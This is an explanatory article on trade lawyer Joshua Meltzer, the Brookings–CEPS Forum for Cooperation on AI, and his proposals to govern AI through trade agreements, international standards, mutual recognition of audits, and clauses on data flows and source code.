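# Joshua Meltzer and the Forum for Cooperation on AI: trade rules, standards and international AI governance

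## Joshua Meltzer, the Forum for Cooperation on AI, and the trade rules involved

Joshua P. Meltzer is an Australian trade lawyer who argues that governments can handle much of the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) through trade agreements and technical standards. He developed the argument at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, where he became a senior fellow in 2010. He helped found the Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI, "the Forum") with colleagues at Brookings and at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a research institute in Brussels. In the Forum, officials from seven governments discuss AI policy with outside experts.

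A firm may train an AI model in Canada, run it on servers in Ireland and sell access to it in Japan. Each government can set its own requirements for data, testing and paperwork, and a small firm may decide that meeting them is not worthwhile in some of those markets. Trade negotiators have faced much the same difficulty with cars, food and medical equipment for decades, and Meltzer proposes to reuse what they developed. It is not obvious that trade rules suit AI governance, because negotiators wrote most of them to stop governments from imposing needless barriers, and much of AI governance involves getting governments to impose necessary ones.

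### From trade negotiator to writer on AI

Meltzer came to AI late, from trade law. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2016), he interned in 2002 at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the Geneva body whose members set common rules for world trade, and helped draft a ruling in a trade dispute. From 2003 to 2007 he was a legal adviser in Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. He negotiated the investment chapters of agreements with Malaysia and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, and advised the government on whether its draft laws complied with its trade commitments. He then spent almost three years as First Secretary at the Australian embassy in Washington, reporting mainly on American climate and energy policy, before moving to Brookings in November 2010.

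His early papers there dealt with climate measures and trade, such as the European Union's attempt to regulate the emissions of foreign airlines. By 2014 he was writing about the internet as a channel for trade and the importance of letting data cross borders. In testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, Meltzer argued that platforms such as eBay and Amazon had removed many of the obstacles that used to keep small firms from exporting, including costly payment systems and distrustful buyers. He also served as an expert witness in Schrems II, according to Melbourne Law School's *Dr Joshua Meltzer*. In its 2020 ruling in that case, the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States.

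Meltzer's work on data extended easily to AI because AI developers need data and computing power and often get both from abroad. He co-wrote the Forum's 2021 report on aligning AI rules, then alone wrote a 2023 report on trade policy for foundation models, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. He returned to the subject in a 2025 paper on distributed governance, in which many overlapping bodies govern without a central authority.

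Much of Meltzer's other work in 2025 had little to do with AI. The latest pieces Brookings lists for him are a tracker of President Trump's tariffs, kept with Dozie Ezi-Ashi and dated December 2, 2025, and two September articles written with Maricarmen Barrón Esper. One article was about the formal start of the review of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), and the other was about whether China was avoiding American tariffs by going through Mexico and Canada.

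Meltzer has since left Brookings for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. *USMCA Forward 2026* (Anner, Appleton and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays on the North American trade pact published in March, lists him as one of three editors and notes that he did the editing before taking the new role. Melbourne Law School's biography still places him at Brookings, but Brookings' *Experts* directory no longer includes him.

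### How the Forum works

Brookings and CEPS founded the Forum in 2019, according to *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2021). An introduction on the Brookings site, *Why international cooperation matters in the development of artificial intelligence strategies*, puts the founding in early 2020. The roundtables began in June 2020. The Forum started as a transatlantic conversation among Canada, the EU, the UK and the US. Australia, Japan and Singapore joined soon afterwards, and the enlarged group had met nine times by October 2021, according to CEPS's *FCAI publishes progress report* (2021). Kerry and colleagues put the seven participants' share of world output at almost 50 percent and describe them as linked by trade, security interests and democratic values. The Forum calls them "like-minded" countries. China does not take part, although the 2021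 report discusses it at length.

Meltzer (2023), in *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models*, calls the Forum a "track-1.5 dialogue". In diplomacy, track 1 means official talks between governments, and track 2 means unofficial talks among private experts. In track 1.5, senior officials meet with people from companies, universities and civil society, and nobody negotiates a text. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) explains that the Forum also follows the Chatham House rule, so participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Officials can therefore suggest ideas that their ministers have not approved, but outsiders cannot tell which government favored what.

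The discussions then feed into publications. The 2021 report's fifteen recommendations draw on eight roundtables, individual interviews with participants and the five authors' own research. They are the authors' own views and bind no government. The nearest thing to an official reception was a speech at the report's launch by Nadine Dorries, then the UK's digital secretary, who called it "excellent", though this did not amount to adopting it. The authors also present their ideas to officials. At a session in December 2022 the group reviewed progress on the recommendations, and in May 2024 the Forum's leaders presented their "recipe for global governance", which weighed a network of existing forums against a new international body.

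Brookings publishes short summaries of the later dialogues, which show how the agenda changed. In 2021 the main concerns were a common definition of AI, a shared way of classifying risk, and cooperation on standards. Dialogue 15, in October 2022, was still about similar issues and covered the EU's AI Act and Canada's proposed AI law. The Forum held a session on generative AI in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. Over the following year it discussed the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, national strategies in Africa, and the new AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. The July 2025 session was about AI sovereignty, meaning how far a country should control the models and computing it depends on, and the November 2025 session was about electricity and water for data centers. Dialogue 29, on March 31, 2026, covered the uneven spread of AI use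 among firms, countries and groups of people. The Forum met again that July.

Brookings dates Dialogue 24, on the safety institutes, to November 15, 2025, but the correct year is almost certainly 2024. According to the summary, the dialogue came before the institutes' first network meeting, which was held in San Francisco in November 2024. The 2025 date would also place it after Dialogue 27 and three days before Dialogue 28.

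In 2021 Kerry and colleagues listed "An AI trade agreement: partners, content, and strategy" among the subjects for future dialogues. None of the fifteen summaries from October 2022 to March 2026 describes a session on it, though they repeatedly mention standards, the G7 and the UN. Participants may well have discussed trade law in passing, but the detailed case for putting AI rules into trade agreements seems to be Meltzer's own project, developed alongside the Forum, rather than something seven governments worked out together.

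The Forum's leadership has also changed. An older biography, Encompass' *Josh Meltzer*, lists Meltzer and Cameron Kerry, a former acting US Secretary of Commerce, as co-leads. The Forum's 2026 page, from Brookings, lists Kerry; Elham Tabassi, who directs the Brookings initiative on AI and emerging technology; and Andrea Renda, the director of research at CEPS.

### Who pays

Technology companies help to fund both Brookings and CEPS. In Meltzer's 2023 report, Brookings thanks IBM and google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, for supporting its Global Economy and Development program, where he worked. It also discloses that Meta, PwC, McKinsey and Goldman Sachs, all of which the report mentions, are donors. Brookings includes its usual statement that the conclusions are solely the author's and that it has an "absolute commitment to quality, independence, and impact". The 2021 report lists more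 Brookings donors, including Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and names Facebook, Google and Microsoft as donor members of CEPS. In that report, both institutes explicitly state that no donation influenced the findings.

Meltzer's 2023 proposals include lower barriers to hardware, data and cloud computing, which several of these donors sell. His present employer sells them too, though he made the proposals more than two years before his move became public. This overlap of interests does not show that money shaped his advice. He was writing about the importance of cross-border data flows in 2014, and a company can support a scholar who already agrees with it without influencing what he writes. The overlap does mean that the proposals need testing on their merits, especially where a cloud provider's interests might differ from the public's.

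### The trade rules

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool for reading X-rays from a foreign company. If the software arrives inside a scanner, the hospital has imported a good. If the hospital uploads its images to the company's servers and gets the readings back over the internet, it has imported a service, even though the model may be the same. Trade law treats goods and services very differently, and much of Meltzer's argument depends on this difference.

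The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) covers the scanner. An importing country may regulate the scanner's electrical safety, but if a relevant international standard exists, the government must base its rule on it unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's aim. The standard is voluntary, but the agreement gives it legal weight because a government that departs from it may have to defend its reasons before a WTO panel. No equally firm rule applies to services. Kerry and colleagues point out that most AI standards will concern services and so fall outside the TBT rule. They recommend extending the rule to services.

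An international standard is a specification that experts agree on in a body such as ISO/IEC, the joint committee of two global standards organizations. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets out how an organization should manage its AI systems, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and what it records. A company can adopt it without any government's involvement. Checking whether a company or product meets a standard is called conformity assessment. An outside auditor might certify the company, or a laboratory might test a product such as a scanner. Other countries may not accept the resulting certificate, so the company may have to pay for a second audit abroad. Under a mutual recognition agreement (MRA), governments promise to accept the results of each other's auditors and laboratories, even if their rules differ. This requires them to trust each other's testers, which is hard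 while the methods for testing AI are still unsettled.

Meltzer also borrows from the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, the SPS Agreement, which requires governments to base protective measures on a risk assessment. In the best-known case, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1998 against the EU's ban on meat from hormone-treated cattle because the EU had not based it on a proper risk assessment. Whether one finds this reassuring or alarming as a model for AI probably depends on how much one trusts the available evidence on AI risks.

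Smaller groups of countries can go further than the WTO in a free trade agreement (FTA), such as the USMCA, which has been in force since 2020. According to CSIS's *Reinforce, Don’t Reopen*, the USMCA's digital trade chapter covers the movement of data across borders, stops governments from forcing companies to store data locally (data localization), and bars them from demanding a company's source code as a condition of doing business.

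These commitments have exceptions. Under the USMCA, a government may not block a business from sending information abroad. But it could still forbid a private clinic to send patients' X-rays overseas if the ban were necessary for a legitimate public aim such as privacy, did not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised protection for local firms, and restricted transfers no more than the aim required. Meltzer stresses that such exceptions leave governments room to protect consumers and privacy. How much room they have depends largely on the meaning of "necessary", which a panel of trade arbitrators decides if another government brings a dispute.

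A digital economy agreement (DEA) deals only with digital matters and leaves out tariffs on goods. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed an early one, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, in 2020. Meltzer cites it and the FTA between New Zealand and the UK as already containing provisions specific to AI. He describes these provisions as focused on cooperation and alignment, which is a much softer commitment than a ban on data localization.

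A practical reason for preferring small groups is that the WTO decides by consensus. At its 2026 ministerial conference, members failed to extend a long-standing moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions. Singapore's ambassador, Hung Seng Tan, said 164 of 166 members supported a four-year extension, according to *2026 Global Services Summit* (2026), an account by the American services-industry group CSI of its May meeting. Sixty-six members have gone ahead with a separate E-Commerce Agreement that includes a permanent moratorium. Tan called the agreement "proof of concept" for like-minded countries acting on their own, but it takes effect only 30 days after the 45th member formally accepts it.

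Small agreements can be fragile too. On July 1, 2026, the US government declined to renew the USMCA, as Brookings' *USMCA fails to renew—but it's not over yet* (2026) reports. The agreement remains in force, and ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) urges the three governments to use the review to modernize its digital chapter. But without renewal, the three countries must review the agreement every year, and it expires in 2036 unless all of them agree to extend it, under the procedure Anner and colleagues describe. Any AI commitment that negotiators add to the USMCA would be subject to the same reviews and expiry date.

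## Aligning AI regulation and standards among like-minded countries

Trade negotiators can write AI rules into a treaty only if their governments roughly agree on what the rules should be. The Forum's 2021 report, which Meltzer wrote with Cameron Kerry, Andrea Renda, Alex Engler and Rosanna Fanni, is about how to reach that agreement. When it was published, the European Commission had recently proposed the EU's AI Act, while the other six governments mostly had strategies, ethical guidelines and some rules for their own agencies.

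### The argument for aligning early

Kerry and colleagues first argue that AI research needs large amounts of data, computing power and skilled people, so countries that pool these resources should get more for their money than countries that duplicate each other's work. They cite figures showing that international teams wrote 27.8 percent of AI papers in 2019, and that training an advanced model could cost over a million dollars. Research was therefore already international and expensive, but that doesn't mean governments needed to organize it. Training costs have since grown many times over, and a few private companies have paid most of them without any joint government program.

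The authors argue that differences between national rules raise costs. A developer might have to build a separate version of a model for each market and store its data differently in each, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. Their two main pieces of evidence are not about AI. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2018 that divergent regulation cost financial firms about $780 billion a year, or 5 to 10 percent of their turnover, and that smaller firms suffered more. And the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, seems to have hurt Google's and Facebook's advertising revenue less than that of smaller ad companies. But because the GDPR is one law for the whole EU, this suggests that regulation burdens small firms more without showing that *divergent* regulation does. Nobody could have measured the cost of divergent AI laws in 2021, because there were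 hardly any. A firm can also avoid some of the cost by building to the strictest rules and selling the same product everywhere.

The evidence that governments share principles was much better. Forty-two countries had signed the OECD's AI principles, and in one analysis of 22 ethics documents, accountability, privacy, fairness, transparency and cybersecurity each appeared in more than 70 percent. The authors admit that governments still differ on how to apply these principles. A regulator who wants a model to be both accurate and explainable may have to trade some of one for the other, and a list of principles gives no guidance on how much.

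They conclude that governments should align now, while their policies are young. They write that "it is reasonable to assume" that AI policy is less tied to older legal traditions than other fields are. Their own account of the AI Act is evidence against this assumption, since the EU built much of the Act on its existing product safety law. They do not ask for identical laws, because countries have different legal systems and priorities. They also think some variety is useful because governments can learn from each other's experience.

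### The fifteen recommendations

Nine of the recommendations are about regulation, one about data, four about standards and one about joint research. Several involve little more than regular exchanges, for example on how governments buy AI systems or hold their makers accountable.

The definition of AI in a law determines which products the law covers. If one country counts a simple credit-scoring program as AI and another does not, a lender using it faces AI rules in only one of them. The Forum wanted countries to share a broad definition that did not depend on any particular technique, and it warned that agreement would be much harder once the EU had finished its law. Governments probably came closer to carrying out this recommendation than most of the others. The final AI Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations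 or decisions, which closely follows a definition that OECD members adopted in 2023. The OECD was already working on a definition in 2021, so it is hard to say how much the Forum influenced the result.

Countries can agree on a "risk-based" approach to AI regulation and still disagree about what it requires. Roughly, the approach means that a music recommender should face fewer rules than a system that decides which patients a hospital treats first. Governments still have to decide which harms count, how to weigh them against benefits, and who does the assessing. The EU's proposal sorted AI into four levels by the danger it posed to people's safety and fundamental rights. Under American guidance at the time, agencies were to compare costs and benefits and did not need to reduce every foreseeable risk. If a tool detected cancer better than most doctors but worked less well for one ethnic group,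 a regulator trying to maximize total benefit might approve it immediately, while one protecting equal treatment might make the developer fix it first. Both could call their approach risk-based. Kerry and colleagues suggest tracking how each country classifies AI applications, which would help companies even if the classifications never converged.

Some uses of AI may be too dangerous to allow even with safeguards. The authors propose that the seven governments agree on a short list of "redlines", starting with uses such as general social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens on their behavior, and add to it as agreement grows. Even a short list is hard to word. The EU's draft would have banned certain manipulative systems, but the authors point out that many ordinary consumer apps manipulate people to some extent. The EU's bans, including one on social scoring, have applied since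 February 2025.

The paper also proposes a joint platform for regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules suspended. Data protection authorities in the UK, Norway and France had already set up sandboxes for AI that uses personal data. The seven governments would first record their experiments in a shared repository and later design their sandboxes alike, so that a company might need to go through only one. The repository requires no agreement about risk or law, so it could start quickly. Accepting another country's sandbox results is harder, because a regulator would have to trust that foreign officials had supervised the test properly.

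### Joint research, and research with China

The recommendation for large joint research projects rests on the idea that officials who have to build something together will settle questions they might otherwise discuss indefinitely. A project would have to address a serious global problem, need more resources than one country could easily provide, and produce results that everyone, including poorer countries, can use. The proposed models are CERN (the European particle physics laboratory), the Human Genome Project and the International Space Station. The paper acknowledges that these projects flourished in the friendlier 1990s and that rivalry between governments would make similar ones harder now.

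The Forum compared possible projects at a roundtable on February 10, 2022. The resulting Brookings paper, *AI cooperation on the ground*, recommends two: using AI to monitor and manage climate change, and developing privacy-enhancing technologies. With one such technology, federated learning, several hospitals can train a shared model without handing over patient records, because each trains the model on its own data and passes on only the changes to the model. Ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, agreed in 2019 to use the method on clinical trial data. Privacy-enhancing technologies seem the better choice for the Forum, because disputes over personal data get in the way of many other kinds of cooperation.

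The governments also had to decide how to deal with China, by then a major research partner of all seven. Kerry, Meltzer and Matt Sheehan address this in *Can democracies cooperate with China on AI research?* (2023), a working paper that followed a Forum roundtable in December 2021. China and the United States had become each other's largest collaborators in AI research, while the Chinese state was using AI for mass surveillance, most notably of the Uyghur minority. Kerry, Meltzer and Sheehan propose "rebalancing" collaboration rather than ending it or continuing it unchanged. Governments, universities and companies would weigh the benefits and risks of particular kinds of collaboration.

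Science|Business' *US report urges democratic countries to clamp down on AI research links* (2023) describes the report's proposals for limiting research with China. Universities would check whether a joint project gives Chinese partners something they could not learn from the published paper, such as engineering know-how or a private dataset. At a minimum, they would review partnerships with seven Chinese universities that have strong military ties. Conferences would stay open, and American companies could keep their AI laboratories in China. The most contentious suggestion is that universities consider screening out "high risk students", such as members of the Chinese Communist Party. Membership alone is a crude test, because the party has nearly 100 million members, many of whom presumably have nothing to do with the military.

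The paper's argument for acting together is stronger, because if the United States alone cut its ties, Chinese researchers could learn much the same things from European partners. Holger Hoos, an AI professor at RWTH Aachen University, welcomed the emphasis on coordination but called the paper "US-centric". He thought Europe would do better to invest more in its own research than to limit exchanges.

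### How voluntary standards become binding

Meltzer, writing alone in 2023, argues that AI standards may become binding in practice even though they are formally voluntary. Under the AI Act, for example, a company that makes a high-risk system must have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. It may design these itself and convince the authorities that they are adequate. But if it follows a European standard that the Commission has approved for this purpose, the authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. Most companies will probably follow the standard because doing so is legally safer. The people who write it therefore decide much of what the law means in practice.

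Meltzer also works out the details of the joint 2021 proposal to extend the TBT Agreement's rule on standards to services. Trade agreements would newly commit governments to basing AI regulation on international standards, however developers deliver the AI, with some flexibility for local needs. If a government used the international standard, its rule would be presumed consistent with the agreement.

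Suppose a Canadian company makes software that finds fractures in X-rays and wants to sell it to a German hospital as part of a scanner. A European testing organization, or "notified body," has to assess the product before the sale. The company has already paid a Canadian laboratory to test it for sale in Canada. Without a mutual recognition agreement (MRA) for these tests, the notified body has to repeat the testing, and the company pays and waits a second time. With an MRA, the Canadian laboratory can test the scanner against the EU's rules in Canada, and the German authorities accept the result. The company still has to satisfy both sets of rules unless Canada and the EU base them on the same standard, which the TBT Agreement pushes them to do because the scanner is a good.

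If the hospital instead uploads its X-rays to the company's servers, the AI Act still applies, since it covers AI systems however the customer gets them. But if trade lawyers classify the sale as a service, the TBT Agreement does not apply, and Canada cannot use it to complain that the EU has ignored an international standard. An MRA that covers only physical devices would not apply either, so the company might need a second assessment for software that had already passed as part of the scanner. With Meltzer's extended rule and an MRA covering services, the cloud version could get the same treatment as the scanner.

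MRAs would do less for AI in general than this example suggests, because they help only where the law requires an outside assessment. Kerry and colleagues explain that the EU's proposal required one for AI in products that already needed safety approval and for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Makers of most other high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, would check their own compliance, so there would be no foreign laboratory to recognize.

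Software also changes after the sale. If a company retrains a model that a laboratory certified in March, the certificate may be of little use by June. Meltzer proposes auditing more than the finished product. Auditors could examine the developer's organization, the model and its data, and the applications that other companies later build on it. Governments would then need to recognize each other's auditors and reports, so they would have to agree on who is competent to audit a foundation model and what a good audit contains.

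### Europe's own standards

Meltzer himself raises the most serious objection to this plan. The international standards ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 help an organization manage risks to its own objectives. A bank might use them to avoid losses, lawsuits and embarrassment from a faulty lending model. The AI Act is meant to protect the loan applicants, including their fundamental rights, such as the right not to be discriminated against. A model that unlawfully turned away a small group of applicants might cost the bank very little. So the EU could reasonably decide that these standards are inappropriate for its purposes, and the TBT Agreement allows a government to depart from a standard on that ground.

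Meltzer argues that trade agreements should require governments to develop domestic standards openly, let all interested parties comment, and make regulators give reasons for their decisions. Other countries could then be more confident that a departure from an international standard met a real need and was not disguised protection for local companies.

Europe has since done largely what Meltzer feared. In May 2026, CEN and CENELEC, the two European organizations writing the AI Act's standards, published a draft called *AI Risk Management* (2026). It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It defines risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, whereas ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. But much of the draft's method, such as tracing how a hazard leads to a hazardous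 situation and then to harm, resembles ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices.

The German standards body DIN's listing, *AI Risk Management* (2026), gives November 11, 2026 as the end of the German public enquiry on the draft. The quality management standard is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first published standard in support of the Act, and it became applicable as a harmonized standard on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, already covered much of the same subject, but a company certified under it does not get the AI Act's presumption of compliance and must also check its procedures against the European text.

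Europe's process partly meets Meltzer's procedural test. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) emphasizes that all national members and stakeholders can comment during the enquiry. But it also describes a temporary measure to speed up the work, which lets the organizations skip the final vote if the enquiry on a draft goes well and leave the comments for the standard's next version. A company could point out a serious problem, and the first edition could still be published without a fix. Of the Forum's seven participants, only the EU and the UK have national bodies among the members, so a Canadian or Japanese company needs another way to take part, such as through a European subsidiary.

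The duty to give reasons is harder to find. The risk draft includes a short annex on ISO 31000, and its statement about organizations' own risks is a reason of sorts. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission assesses whether a standard accurately reflects the AI Act before officially listing it. That description does not mention comparing the standard with international standards.

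Meltzer's reply helps other governments distinguish a sincere departure from a protectionist one, but even perfect procedures would leave a larger problem, because the Canadian company has to deal with two standards either way. In this case the European reason looks sincere, and the company still faces the cost that the Forum wanted to avoid.

### China in the standards bodies

International standards are also less useful if China and the West write separate ones. Kerry and colleagues therefore want China to take part in bodies such as ISO/IEC and the IEEE, an engineers' association, as long as industry experts lead the work. They worry that the Chinese government directs Chinese companies' contributions to suit its strategy. They also think China could use international standards to help its companies sell abroad while keeping its home market closed.

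Meltzer and his co-authors expect the standards bodies' own rules to limit China's influence. Each country has one vote in ISO and IEC, so China cannot gain votes by sending more delegates. In the IEEE, where individuals are members, Chinese experts have gained more say, but proposals still have to persuade other engineers. Meltzer and his co-authors report, on evidence they call anecdotal, that by 2021 Chinese efforts to promote standards without technical merit had not succeeded in these bodies. They also propose funding more academics and small companies to attend, and agreeing on penalties, including trade measures, for governments that use the bodies to stall.

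The penalties are hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan. Kerry and colleagues warn governments against turning standards bodies into a forum for geopolitical competition, but a country facing trade measures over its conduct in a technical committee would probably see the measures as geopolitical. Proving that a delegation was stalling would also be difficult, since experts often have honest reasons to object to a draft. Industry-led standard-setting is not necessarily neutral either. Kerry and colleagues observe that a company with enough users can turn its own technology into the standard, and the largest Western AI companies have as much interest in doing so as Chinese ones.

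### US–EU alignment since 2022

The US–EU Trade and Technology Council (TTC) came closest to testing the Forum's approach. In December 2022 the two sides adopted a joint roadmap for AI, which Meltzer describes in his 2023 report. They agreed to develop shared terms, support international standards and track new risks together. They also promised to base their own regulations and regional standards on international standards where appropriate. In May 2023 they published a glossary of 65 AI terms, including technical ones such as "reinforcement learning" and others that involved value judgments, such as "human-centric AI".

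A glossary is a modest achievement, but it helps because regulators who define "accuracy" differently will struggle to accept each other's tests. Meltzer saw the glossary as groundwork for common standards and audits. He expected the TTC to move faster than larger forums, but thought its main weakness was having only two members.

The change of US government mattered more. The TTC's ministers held their sixth meeting in Belgium in April 2024 and no seventh in 2025. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month Vice President JD Vance criticized European technology regulation at an AI summit in Paris. In July the White House, in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from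 its AI Risk Management Framework. Meltzer had proposed writing that framework into trade agreements as a shared tool for assessing risk, and he counted discrimination and misinformation among the main risks of large language models. Agreements that followed his proposal would have cited a document that one government could rewrite for its own political reasons.

The EU kept its law but delayed the most demanding parts, the duties for high-risk AI systems. Its Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This gives CEN and CENELEC more time to finish the risk management standard before companies need it, and other governments more time to comment on it. American regulators, however, no longer have a working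 TTC through which to comment.

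## Using trade agreements to govern data, source code and AI risk

A forum like the TTC can stop meeting when a new government loses interest. Trade agreements are harder to abandon, and many already contain rules that affect AI, although their negotiators were mostly thinking about online shopping and cloud storage. Meltzer first applied these rules to AI and later proposed new ones.

### From data flows to AI

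Meltzer's 2018 Brookings paper, *The impact of artificial intelligence on international trade*, explains how restrictions on moving data abroad affect AI. A developer of speech recognition needs recordings from many countries because accents, slang and rarer words vary. If governments forbid companies to take recordings abroad, the developer has less to train on. Data localization also makes cloud computing more expensive, because cloud companies save money by spreading their work over data centers in several countries.

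He expected small countries to suffer most. American and Chinese developers can train on data from their own large populations, but a country of five million people that wants accurate medical AI needs patient data from elsewhere. Other governments have to let that data out, so the country cannot get it by changing its own laws. This is a good argument for a treaty. The argument is weaker for chatbots, whose developers train largely on public web pages that localization laws rarely cover.

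Meltzer also argued that AI increases trade, citing a study of eBay as evidence in both 2018 and 2023. In 2014 eBay replaced Bing Translator with its own machine-translation system, at first mainly between English and Spanish. Experts judged 90 percent of the new Spanish item titles acceptable, up from 82 percent, according to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*. Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu used eBay's records to compare trade before and after the change. Meltzer reports that exports through eBay to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by 17.5 percent, a figure he took from a 2018 draft. The journal version, *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, gives 10.9 percent. Meltzer still used the higher figure in his 2023 report, about four years after the journal version came out.

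Even 10.9 percent is a large effect for a modest improvement in translation. Brynjolfsson warned against generalizing from it, because most companies have to change much more than eBay did to benefit from AI. The study also measures AI's effect on trade. Meltzer's policy argument depends on how trade rules affect AI, and he gives no comparable figure for that.

His clearest example of a data restriction is the EU's GDPR, which lets companies send personal data abroad freely only if the European Commission finds that the receiving country protects privacy about as well as the EU does. Otherwise they need another legal mechanism, such as standard contractual clauses. In Schrems II, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Commission's finding for the United States because American intelligence agencies could obtain Europeans' data and Europeans had too little redress in American courts. Meltzer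 criticized the ruling in a Brookings paper, *The Court of Justice of the European Union in Schrems II*, and disclosed there that he had given expert evidence for Facebook in the case.

He thought the ruling was unfair because the EU was demanding limits on American agencies that it could not demand of its own members' agencies, since national security is each member's responsibility. He also expected it to hurt small companies most, because they often cannot store their data in Europe as large companies can. Europe might also cut itself off from the data its AI developers needed. He recommended an international agreement on how to balance security against privacy.

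An ordinary data-flow clause in a trade agreement would not have changed the result in Schrems II, because the court was applying the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ranks above the EU's trade agreements. Limits on surveillance might have changed it. Meltzer proposes that trade agreements cite the principles the OECD adopted in December 2022 on when governments may obtain personal data from companies. The United States and the EU agreed on a new arrangement for data transfers in 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it, but an appeal has gone to the Court of Justice, which decided Schrems II, according to JD Supra's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*. The arrangement remains in force, though CEPA's *US Supreme Court Jeopardizes Transatlantic Data Deal* reports that privacy lawyers are already talking about a "Schrems III".

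### One localization rule under two treaties

If Canada required every company selling AI diagnosis to private clinics to run the software on servers in Canada, an American company with servers in Texas would have to rent or build others there.

The USMCA's digital chapter, in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), forbids this. Its exception for legitimate public aims applies to the article on data transfers, but not to the one on the location of servers. Canada would have to use the treaty's general exceptions, which appear in the International Trade Administration's *Exceptions and General Provisions* (2023) and borrow from the WTO's agreement on services. They allow measures necessary to protect health, for example, or to enforce privacy law. A panel would probably ask whether Canada could protect the records just as well by requiring encryption and a right to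 inspect the servers in Texas. If it could, the rule would probably fail.

Canada might instead argue that foreign servers exposed its clinics to attack by a hostile state. The USMCA lets a government take any measure that "it considers necessary" for its essential security, so a panel would have much less to review.

RCEP, the Asia-Pacific trade pact whose members include China, Japan and Australia, has an almost identical ban. If Thailand adopted the same rule, the ban would be of little use to an Australian company that objected. The pact's e-commerce chapter, which the Australian government's DFAT publishes as *Electronic Commerce*, lets the government that makes a rule decide whether a legitimate public aim makes it necessary. Australia could still argue that the rule was disguised protection for Thai companies, but only in consultations and then before a joint committee, because the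 treaty's dispute procedure does not apply to this chapter. If Thailand called the rule a security measure, Australia could not dispute it at all. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *RCEP's Airtight Data Localization Security Exception* (2021) describes the security exception as giving complete discretion to any government that invokes it.

In his 2023 report, Meltzer contrasts the USMCA's general exceptions with RCEP's security exception. He is right that RCEP leaves governments much freer, but he omits the USMCA's own security exception. RCEP's lack of binding dispute settlement probably matters more than any of these exceptions.

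In *The Digital Decide*, James Bacchus calls RCEP's approach an unwelcome result that a WTO agreement should avoid. A health ministry might well prefer RCEP's approach, since under the USMCA three trade arbitrators could overrule its judgment about patient records. A strict clause also doesn't guarantee compliance. The Wilson Center's *Digital Trade under the USMCA* lists data transfers and server location among the areas where Mexico may have trouble meeting its obligations.

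### Source code and audits

Some governments have required foreign companies to hand over their source code before selling software in the country. American officials complained that China used such demands to obtain technology. Aaronson (2024) names China and Russia as countries that require disclosure. Neither belongs to the USMCA, so its ban on these demands binds the United States, Mexico and Canada, which were not the main countries making them. RCEP includes China, but it only lists source code as a subject for future dialogue.

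The USMCA's ban also covers algorithms expressed in source code. But a regulator or court may require the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, if it protects the code from unauthorized disclosure. If a lender's software seemed to be turning away women unfairly, for example, a regulator could order the foreign supplier to produce the code. Meltzer presents this as a balance between protecting companies and letting governments regulate.

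The allowance may be too narrow for audits done before anyone has complained. A law might require every developer of hiring software to open its code to an inspector before the first sale, and it is unclear whether such a routine check would count as a "specific" examination. It is also unclear whether a private auditor counts as a regulatory body, which matters because the EU leaves much of its product testing to private organizations. University researchers and trade unions clearly do not qualify. The Monitor's *CUSMA 2026 reversing Big Tech's power grab*, which argues against these rules, quotes a 2023 warning from the largest American union federation about lower pay, unsafe workplaces and discrimination.

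Source code matters less for current AI than this dispute suggests. A language model's behavior depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so an inspector could read all the code without learning whether the model favors men when it screens job applications. Testing the model on thousands of invented applications would reveal more, and a ban on demanding source code does not stop a regulator from requiring such tests. The ban would do more harm if it also covered weights. The USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result", and lawyers could argue either way about whether weights fit that definition.

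### Trying ideas in forums, then making them binding

Meltzer's November 2023 report proposes adding to these existing clauses new ones for foundation models, developed in two steps. Governments would first compare experiences and try out ways of cooperating in forums such as the G7, the OECD and the TTC. Once they had agreed on something useful there, or a standards body had produced it, they would write it into a trade agreement.

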